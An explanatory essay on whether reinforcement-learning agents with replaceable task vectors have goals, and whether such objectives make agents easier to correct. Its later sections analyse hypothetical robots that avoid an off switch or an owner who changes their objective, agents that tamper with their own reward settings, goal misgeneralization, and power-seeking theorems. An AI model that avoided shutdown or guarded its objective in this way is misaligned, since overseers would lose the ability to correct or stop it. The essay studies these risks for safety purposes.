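A G1 robot with a single trained network dances, crouches or walks backward, depending on the z it receives. Each z gives the robot something to pursue, but the robot does not choose z, and its owner can replace it at any step. Whether such a robot has goals depends on the definition. Psychologists who study animals test whether behavior changes when an outcome loses its value or an action loses its effect. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts behavior. Some interpretability researchers look for a part of the network they can edit to change its goal while it stays competent.

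### Devaluation and contingency degradation

Following the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine, *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines a goal-directed action as one based on both knowledge of what it causes and the value of that outcome. A habit is a learned response to a situation and depends on neither.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an experiment for each half of the definition. In the devaluation experiment, a rat learns to get one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. The experimenter then lets it eat one of the foods until it is full. A goal-directed rat will prefer the action that leads to the other food. In the contingency degradation experiment, the experimenter starts giving the rat food whether or not it presses the lever, and a goal-directed rat presses less.

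*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* uses a version of the devaluation test for people, in which participants tilt a vending machine left or right. The experimenter tells them that one of the two outcomes is now worth fewer credits. They then choose again without seeing any results, so they can't relearn by trial and error.

Giving a successor-feature agent new reward weights w is like telling someone new prices. Suppose a delivery robot stores one policy for delivering food and one for delivering tools. If the price is 1 for food and 0.5 for tools, the robot uses GPI and delivers food. If the price of food drops to 0, delivering food is worth 0 and delivering tools is worth 0.5, so the robot delivers tools on its next run. A Q-learning robot that has stored only a value of 1 for delivering food keeps delivering it until the lower rewards have changed its estimate.

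The robot does badly when the effect of an action changes instead. Suppose the features count all goods that arrive, and a colleague of the owner starts delivering 1 kg of food whenever the robot chooses B. B is now worth 1.5, while A is still worth 1. But the stored ψ(s, B) is still (0, 1), which gives a value of 0.5, so the robot keeps choosing A. Its prediction for A remains correct, so it never discovers the mistake unless it sometimes tries B. If each update halves the error, the estimated value of B rises to 1 after one try and 1.25 after two, and the robot then switches to B.

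*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* uses a task for people that tests adapting to changed rewards separately from adapting to changed transitions. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence again, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and finally choose between the two opening pictures. An agent with a successor table handles swapped rewards, because its row for each opening picture still predicts the correct third picture. If the third pictures are swapped, it can correct the rows for the second pictures, but the rows for the opening pictures still predict the old endings. An agent that plans with a world model handles both changes.

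Psychologists often equate goal-directed action with model-based learning and habit with model-free learning, as *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* explains. Successor features do not fit this division. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that temporal-difference learning on such representations can produce choices that look model-based. An animal that passes a devaluation test may therefore not be planning. By Dickinson and Balleine's definition, a successor-feature agent is goal-directed in how it responds to changes in what outcomes are worth, but closer to habitual in how it responds to changes in what its actions cause.

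### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), turns this into a number. For a single decision, the calculation is:

1. Choose a utility function U, which gives the value of each outcome.
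2. Predict the system's choices with probabilities proportional to e^{βU}. A β of 0 means random choice, and a higher β means a more reliable pursuit of U.
3. Find the β that predicts the actual choices best, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to them.
4. Subtract the same average for a uniformly random guess.

In their example, a mouse walks toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The best prediction is 80%, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between the two directions gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

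The score depends on which variables U can use. MacDermott and colleagues note that for an agent that follows instructions, these variables have to include the instruction. Suppose the delivery robot can only choose between A and B, and its owner asks for either food or tools on each run:

| Robot | Score if U depends only on the goods | Score if U also depends on the request |
|---|---|---|
| obeys, and the owner always asks for food | 0.69 | 0.69 |
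| obeys, and the owner asks for food on 80% of runs | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| obeys, and the owner asks for food on half of the runs | 0 | 0.69 |
| ignores the owner and flips a coin | 0 | 0 |

An observer who sees only the deliveries can't tell the last two robots apart. An observer who also sees the requests can predict one robot's deliveries perfectly, but the other's are random.

The measure can also show whose goal a robot pursues. When the owner rewarded only x, regression on the food and tool features sent the robot to A. Its choice among A, B and M scores ln 3 = 1.10 against the fitted reward, which is the maximum for three options. The same choice scores 0.41 against the owner's reward. This score is positive because a utility function that the robot *minimizes* also predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative. The score would then be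 −0.41, which would suggest that the robot avoids the delivery its owner wants.

Reaching an easy goal is little evidence that an agent is goal-directed. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four and measured how goal-directed the optimal policy was each time. The policy's score for the true reward fell because more policies did well on that reward by accident. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were rewarded.

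*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. In one example, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse wherever it goes, so wandering at random is as good as any plan. Likewise, when equal rewards for two opposite rooms on the ring of twelve cancel out in z, no behavior counts as evidence for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how fine-grained a goal is. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its path through a maze may be the same in each case.

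The delivery robot's behavior is ambiguous in this way too. If its universal successor features are perfect and its reward weights add up to 1, it chooses A whenever the weight on food is above 0.72, so its choices don't reveal the exact weight. But an engineer can read that weight from z, which nobody can do with a mouse. In this respect, the objection is weaker for agents with an explicit task vector, although the score still depends on which variables the observer includes.

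### Changing the goal while the skills stay

Under the third definition, a system has a separable goal if someone can change one part of it and it then pursues a different outcome as competently as the old one. Agents with a task vector z have this property by design, but only to a degree. For example, FB-CPR never reached a lying or sitting pose, so it is much less competent with some values of z than with others.

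The three definitions can disagree about the same system. Suppose one robot computes ψ·w with w = (1, 0), which nobody ever changes, and another uses Q-learning and also always delivers food. They behave identically, so both score 0.69 on the predictive measure. An engineer with access to w can turn the first robot into a tool carrier at once, but has to retrain the second. If the manufacturer seals w, the first robot fails the devaluation test too, because ψ·w is then a fixed table of Q-values. Separability therefore depends on a system's internal structure and on who can access the relevant part.

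The animal that Barreto and colleagues describe changes its own w as it gets hungry or thirsty. Eating until it is full lowers the weight on food, so the animal passes the devaluation test in the same way as a rat. Barreto and colleagues treat each w as a separate task, so in their framing the animal's goal changes several times a day. One could also say that the animal has a single permanent goal, to stay fed and watered, and that its hunger is part of the state.

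Describing an animal as having changing goals leads to different predictions than describing it as maximizing one reward that takes hunger into account. Under the first description, the product ψ·w applies the present weights to the whole future, so a thirsty animal with a weight of 0 on food gains nothing from eating on its way to the water, even if it will be hungry an hour later. Under the second, the animal would eat on the way. If the animal walks past the food, the description with changing goals fits better.

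If nobody supplies a z, an FB network has no policy to run. It can still make its predictions, but it produces no behavior to predict and has no outcome to devalue. A program could supply random vectors instead, and the robot would then pursue a goal on each run that nobody had chosen. A robot that switches at random between food and tools scores 0 if the observer cannot see z and 0.69 if the observer can. Even with random vectors, the humanoid controllers would keep their trained preference for human-like movement.

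A network and the person who sets z can together do things that neither could do alone. When the colleague starts delivering food, the owner can set w to (0, 0.5), and the robot immediately switches to B. The pair passes the contingency test even though ψ is still wrong. But w no longer describes what the owner values, since food is worth as much as before. It is only an instruction that produces the right behavior, and the goal belongs to the owner.

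Rajcic and Søgaard object that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) models a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond strategically, and that it becomes intractable to calculate when two agents anticipate each other. This is less of a problem for a robot and its owner if the robot takes its task vector z as given and doesn't predict how the owner will react to it.

### What competence at many goals requires

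An agent can only switch between goals successfully if it knows enough about its environment to reach them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a world model, and that an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices alone.

The proof uses bets. Suppose the door from the hall to the workshop opens with a probability P that the observer doesn't know. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals, either that the door opens at most r times in ten attempts or that it opens more than r times. The robot's actions reveal which goal it chose. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal robot therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 6 or less and on "at most r" when r is 7 or more. From this switch, the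 observer can conclude that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74.

For imperfect agents, the theorem bounds the error of the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent and 0.14 for one with δ = 0.5. The bound is of little use for rare transitions, where even a small absolute error can be larger than P.

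The result requires multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

FB agents do not generally meet the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Do FB agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states and fixed dynamics | In the corridor and grid worlds, but not for bodies with continuous positions |
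| Every state is reachable from every other | In the corridor, but not for the delivery robot, whose runs end |
| The agent observes the full state | In many simulations, but not on a physical robot |
| The agent accepts ordered subgoals and either-or goals | Not in general, because z stands for a sum of rewards over states |
| Its failure rate on these goals has a known limit | No, because a finite d gives no such guarantee |

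A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that do not observe everything and reduces the variety of goals that the proof needs. This does not help with ordered goals, because an ordinary FB policy receives only the current state and z. It cannot count how often the door has opened, just as the corridor robot could not follow a patrol from an average of B. A separate program could count the openings and send a new z after each attempt. The theorem might then apply to the program and the network together, but some of the knowledge could be in the program.

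An exact FB representation contains a world model for a simpler reason. We can calculate every transition, including random ones, from a complete table and the policy it describes. For example, we can use Dayan's table for "always left" with γ = 0.5 to find where "right" leads from the hall. The row for this action is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which must equal one visit to the next room plus half of that room's own row under the policy. This sum is (2, 0, 0) for the kitchen, (1, 1, 0) for the hall and (0.5, 0.5, 1) for the workshop, so "right" must lead to the workshop.

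When the table is approximate, small errors can ruin the calculation. At γ = 0.99, each row adds up to 100, and the one-step probabilities are small differences between large numbers, so a 1% error in the table can be as large as the probabilities. A network can therefore be good enough to guide behavior and still give a poor one-step model. In an environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues did recover fairly accurate models, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They stress that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan.

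### Separable goals in other networks

Most trained networks have no input like z, but training might still produce something that plays the same role. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for it in a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions of the network's destination based on the cheese's distance from the corner and from the point where the two routes split were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

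Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network marked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the network's preferred action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. When they raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, the network often moved to the corresponding spot instead of to the real cheese.

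This control was only partial. Spots far from the usual route to the corner were hard to target, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Subtracting the activity that the cheese caused made the network seek cheese less, but adding more of that activity had no effect.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as retargetable goal representations. A more cautious reading is that the channels hold the network's information about where the cheese is, in which case editing them would resemble changing the delivery robot's state rather than its w. Their finding that subtracting the cheese activity often has the same effect as hiding the cheese supports this reading. An edit would show a separable goal in the stronger sense only if it made the network seek a different kind of object with the same skill.

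Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goals without locating them. They trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether it was trained with sparse or dense losses, and took sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this leaves the question of granularity open. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not identify a part of the network that someone could replace to change its goal.

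Language models provide evidence about the other half of the factorization, the predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 70B on a random walk through a network of 15 nodes in three tightly connected groups. The model had to predict the next node and received no rewards. The study analyzed the model with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express its internal activity as a small number of active features. The best match with the successor representation had a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the table of one-step transitions.

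To test whether the model used these features, they switched off the one that best matched the temporal-difference error for the successor representation. Accuracy at predicting the next node fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The drop is substantial because the walk usually has four equally likely next steps, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time. The later layers also matched the successor representation less well afterwards.

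The result suggests that training on text alone can produce codes for long-run predictions, but it comes from one model, with autoencoders trained separately for each task, and does not show that the model stores a separate w. In two other tasks with rewards, Demircan and colleagues found features that tracked immediate rewards and others that tracked Q-values. Switching off features that matched the temporal-difference error made the model's choices or predictions worse. They did not test whether the model would competently pursue a new reward if its reward information were replaced with that of another task. A task vector makes this replacement possible by design.

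## Whether a replaceable objective makes an agent easier to correct

If a delivery robot brings the wrong goods, its owner can replace the task vector z and leave the rest of the network alone. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people change its goal or stop it, and an agent with a replaceable objective looks like a good candidate. The hopeful argument has three premises:

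1. The objective is an explicit input, and the agent pursues whatever objective it receives.
2. An overseer can set this input to the objective they want.
3. The agent gains nothing by protecting its current objective.

If all three are true, an overseer can correct the agent at any time by supplying a new z.

### Pursuing a goal other than the one supplied

The main evidence against the first premise is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated it in simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Shah, Varma and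 colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when the designers specify the reward correctly.

The CoinRun agents had no task vector, but FB agents can probably have the same problem, because they compute z from recorded states. If the coin is at the end of the level in every recording, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end agree on every recorded state. Both rewards then give the same z, even if the owner supplies an explicit reward function. The owner therefore cannot tell from z which of the two the agent will pursue once the coin moves.

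It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced this preference to the arbitrary color channel that the agent had learned to use to detect its goal. In a later set of mazes with other objects, shape usually mattered more than color.

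More varied training data can reduce goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels reduced it greatly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that misgeneralization can persist under training that approximately maximizes average reward. For example, if every level offers the same maximum reward and the coin is away from the end in 1% of them, an agent that ignores the coin in those levels loses at most 1% of the possible reward. The paper also proves that misgeneralization cannot persist under training that minimizes the worst-case expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return. Regret-based methods were more robust in its grid worlds, although they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for.

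An agent with a separate policy network can also act against its own value estimates. In some CoinRun tests, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. Its value network gave the highest values just before the wall, but the agent carried on through it all 114 times. FB agents with continuous actions have a separate policy network too, so an engineer who checks only F·z could be wrong about what the agent will do. An agent with only a few discrete actions doesn't have this problem, because it can choose the action with the highest F·z directly.

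Replacing z is clearly better than retraining in one respect, because retraining can leave preferences from the old objective in place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, 96 of them on two goals in sequence, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, since a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences for features of the first goal persisted after training on the second. An FB policy depends only on the current state and z, so an earlier z leaves no such preferences behind unless the network trains in between. However, replacing z does not remove preferences that the designers trained into every policy, such as those from the style reward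 of the humanoid controllers.

### Setting the intended objective

The second premise fails when the overseer cannot express the objective as a z, or when too few labels or the wrong features distort it. Better predictions do not fix this and can make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that agents planning with a biased reward model pursue the wrong goal more competently if their model of the environment improves.

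The delivery robot whose owner wants single-good loads shows the same effect. Regression gives it weights that favor the mixed load. With GPI over the food and tool policies, it undervalues the trip to the depot, so it still takes A or B and earns 1. With perfect universal successor features, it correctly values the trip under the fitted weights at 0.63, against 0.44 for A, so it fetches the mixed load and earns 0.

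Language models also accept replaceable objectives. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes systems in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model develops a plan and the system carries it out. However, the instruction is text, and no equation like Q = ψ·w relates it to the system's behavior. No theorem guarantees that the system acts optimally for the instruction, even under ideal training. Results about task vectors therefore do not carry over to instructions.

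### Why the agent does not guard z

The third premise has the best support. In the FB loss, the prediction for the current state and the target from the next state use the same z, so F learns where the agent would go if z never changed. Universal successor features have the same property.

For example, suppose z currently stands for food, delivering food is worth 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. The short route to the food counter takes two steps and passes through the owner's office. The long route takes four steps and avoids the office. The robot values the short route at 0.9 and the long one at 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so it takes the short one, even if the owner always replaces z with the vector for tools in the office. If the robot anticipated the replacement, it would value the short route at 0, because it would end up delivering tools instead of food, and it would take the long route.

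Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze this difference in general in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider agents that judge the future by their current reward function. Some of these agents expect their later actions to serve whatever reward function they have then, so the only reason they can have to influence their reward function is to preserve it. Others plan as if the current reward function will govern all their later actions, so they have no reason to influence it.

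In one of the paper's examples, a robot starts with a mistaken reward for collecting rocks, and visiting the user changes this to the intended reward for diamonds. An agent that anticipates the change avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores the change does not avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. An ordinary agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, changes its own reward settings so that both rocks and diamonds count, and collects both.

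By this classification, FB agents ignore future changes. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss task vectors, so this is an inference from the loss. Their result also requires that the reward depends only on the state and that the reward function does not affect the state. Suppose the robot shows its current task on a screen, and the kitchen staff only hand food to a robot whose screen shows "food". Losing the food vector then changes the recorded state, and F can learn that fewer food deliveries follow, so the robot would have a reason to keep its z.

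Work on interruptions also suggests that the details of training matter. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) prove that Q-learning does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator, because its target uses the best next action, whatever the operator makes the agent do. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action actually chosen, and they show how to make it safely interruptible too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version of Sarsa that learns from the operator's modified actions and tries to disable its off switch. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that another version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, so whether an algorithm learns about its own policy or a different one does not predict how it reacts.

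Like Q-learning, FB computes its target with the action that π_z would take next, whereas one-step FB uses the next action from the logs. If the logs show robots turning toward the tool counter after every visit to the office, one-step FB learns that the short route does not lead to food, and its robot takes the long way. Using logged actions made FB easier to train, but it may also make FB harder to correct.

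A program that searches for a good z by trial can cause the same problem. For example, if the owner intervenes while LoLA is comparing vectors, a vector whose policy avoids the owner can score higher than the others. The network and the search program together are then not indifferent to changes in z, even though the network alone still is.

Indifference also has a drawback, because an agent that does not guard z from its owner does not guard it from accidents or strangers either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on which risk matters more. They also describe agents that treat feedback as evidence about a fixed, unknown objective. Such agents can plan for corrections without resisting them, but they may ignore a correction they wrongly judge uninformative.

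*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes to turn indifference into a preference for accepting updates. Each action comes in two versions, one that rejects updates and one that accepts them. The reward for either version is the long-run value the action would have if the agent rejected updates, and the accepting version earns a small bonus δ. Because this reward already includes long-run value, the agent considers only the immediate reward. With δ = 0.01, the short route is worth 0.91 if the robot accepts updates and 0.90 if it rejects them, while the long route is worth at most 0.74. The robot therefore takes the short route and accepts the new goal. The construction assumes that the agent could reject updates without penalty.

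### Switching the agent off

A new z doesn't change the robot's surroundings, but a shutdown changes where the robot goes next, and F can learn this from recorded shutdowns. Suppose a switch in the owner's office turns the robot off for good, and the logs show this happening. F then predicts no food deliveries after the robot enters the office. The short route through the office is worth 0 and the long one is still worth 0.73, so the robot avoids the office. It does this because it can't collect the reward once it is off, and no drive to survive is required. If every step carried a penalty instead, the same calculation would send the robot to the switch.

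Even a correction can work like a partial shutdown. If the robot has to stand still for ten steps while the owner changes z, the delivery comes on the twelfth step and is worth 0.9¹¹ = 0.31. A robot that has learned about the delay takes the long route. The owner can avoid this problem by sending the new z by radio.

These conclusions are also inferences from what F predicts. The FB experiments with grids, video games and humanoid bodies did not test whether a trained agent avoids an off switch or a person who changes z.

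### Retargetability and power

A more general result points against the hopeful argument. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study decision procedures whose outcomes depend on an adjustable setting, such as the reward function. They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from the first to the second. They prove that if there are more ways to switch toward a set of outcomes than away from it, the procedure chooses that set for most settings.

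For a small case, suppose a robot can enter a dock that turns it off for good, or go on to a lobby. From the lobby it can enter the kitchen or the workshop, and it stays in whichever it enters. The lobby gives no reward, and γ is 0.5. The rewards 0, 1 and 3 per step go to the three final places in every possible order, and the dock keeps paying its reward after the robot is off:

| Kitchen | Workshop | Dock | Value of the lobby | Value of the dock | Choice |
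|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | lobby |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | lobby |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | lobby |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | lobby |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | dock |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | dock |

The robot stays on in four of the six cases. In the other two, it chooses the dock, but swapping the dock's reward with either room's reward sends it to the lobby instead. These swaps produce four different reward functions. With 99 rooms beyond the lobby, and γ close enough to 1 that the extra step hardly matters, the same argument shows that the robot stays on under at least 99 times as many reward orderings as those under which it chooses the dock.

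The result generalizes an earlier one for optimal policies. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_r[ max_f f·r − r(s) ]

Each f lists the discounted visits of one policy, counting the current state, and r lists the reward of each state. The product f·r multiplies Dayan's table of visits by the reward vector, so power is the best such product, averaged over rewards, apart from scaling and the reward of the starting state. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the power of the dock is 1/2, because the robot gets whatever reward the dock has. The power of the lobby is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

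Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards that assign a value to each type of item in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The list of values plays the same role as w in successor features. A standard deep Q-network never leaves the first room, so changing the values cannot send it elsewhere, but an agent that explores better can go wherever the valuable items are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and agents with a task vector are retargetable by design. Retargetability makes these agents easy to correct, but it also leads most objectives to favor staying on. This is again an inference, and it is only approximate, because Turner and Tadepalli rearrange rewards freely among outcomes and a short z cannot express every arrangement.

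### Which objectives, and who chooses them

What holds for "most objectives" depends on how one counts them. Suppose shutdown ends the run, so the dock is worth 0. The robot never chooses the dock if the rewards of the two rooms are always positive, and always chooses it if they are always negative. If each reward is independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, the robot chooses the dock only when both are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick rewards at random, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids bad power-seeking.

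Tarsney treats random goals as representing ignorance about what an agent wants. He requires that no outcome is favored in advance and that no utility function is ruled out. An owner who has just set z is not ignorant in this way and can calculate F·z near the off switch. If F is accurate there, that calculation is more informative about this agent than any theorem about most goals.

The theorem becomes more relevant when the owner knows the rewards only in familiar states. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent a random goal from all those that fit its training rewards. They put the agent in a new situation from which it cannot reach any familiar state. If it can reach and keep revisiting n suitable states there, it avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. Their proof also assumes non-negative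 rewards and a high discount factor. In an FB agent, B and z determine the fitted reward of a new state, so it is not random. But that reward may not have been checked, so the owner can still be surprised.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to real agents. Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality but still require a retargetable procedure, and an agent that usually fails to move a cube may not be able to avoid an off switch either. Tarsney notes that the theorems also assume agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards. That weakens them as evidence about AI in general, but FB agents fit the assumption exactly.

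Tarsney defends a moderate version of the claim against two skeptical philosophers. Gallow doubts that power is useful for most goals, and Thorstad argues that the formal theorems do not support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this often does not predict what an agent will do. For example, if one lobby leads to the kitchen and the hall and another leads to the workshop and a storeroom, neither gives more power for every goal. He expects better predictions for agents that have a chance at near-absolute power, which a delivery robot does not have.

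Finally, the theorems show that few objectives favor shutdown, but an owner can choose one of those few by setting z to B(dock), if the logs include the dock. The robot then walks to the dock by itself. While z still stood for food, the robot had a reason to avoid the dock but no reason to prevent the change of z. An owner who wants to stop the robot should therefore replace its objective before using the switch.
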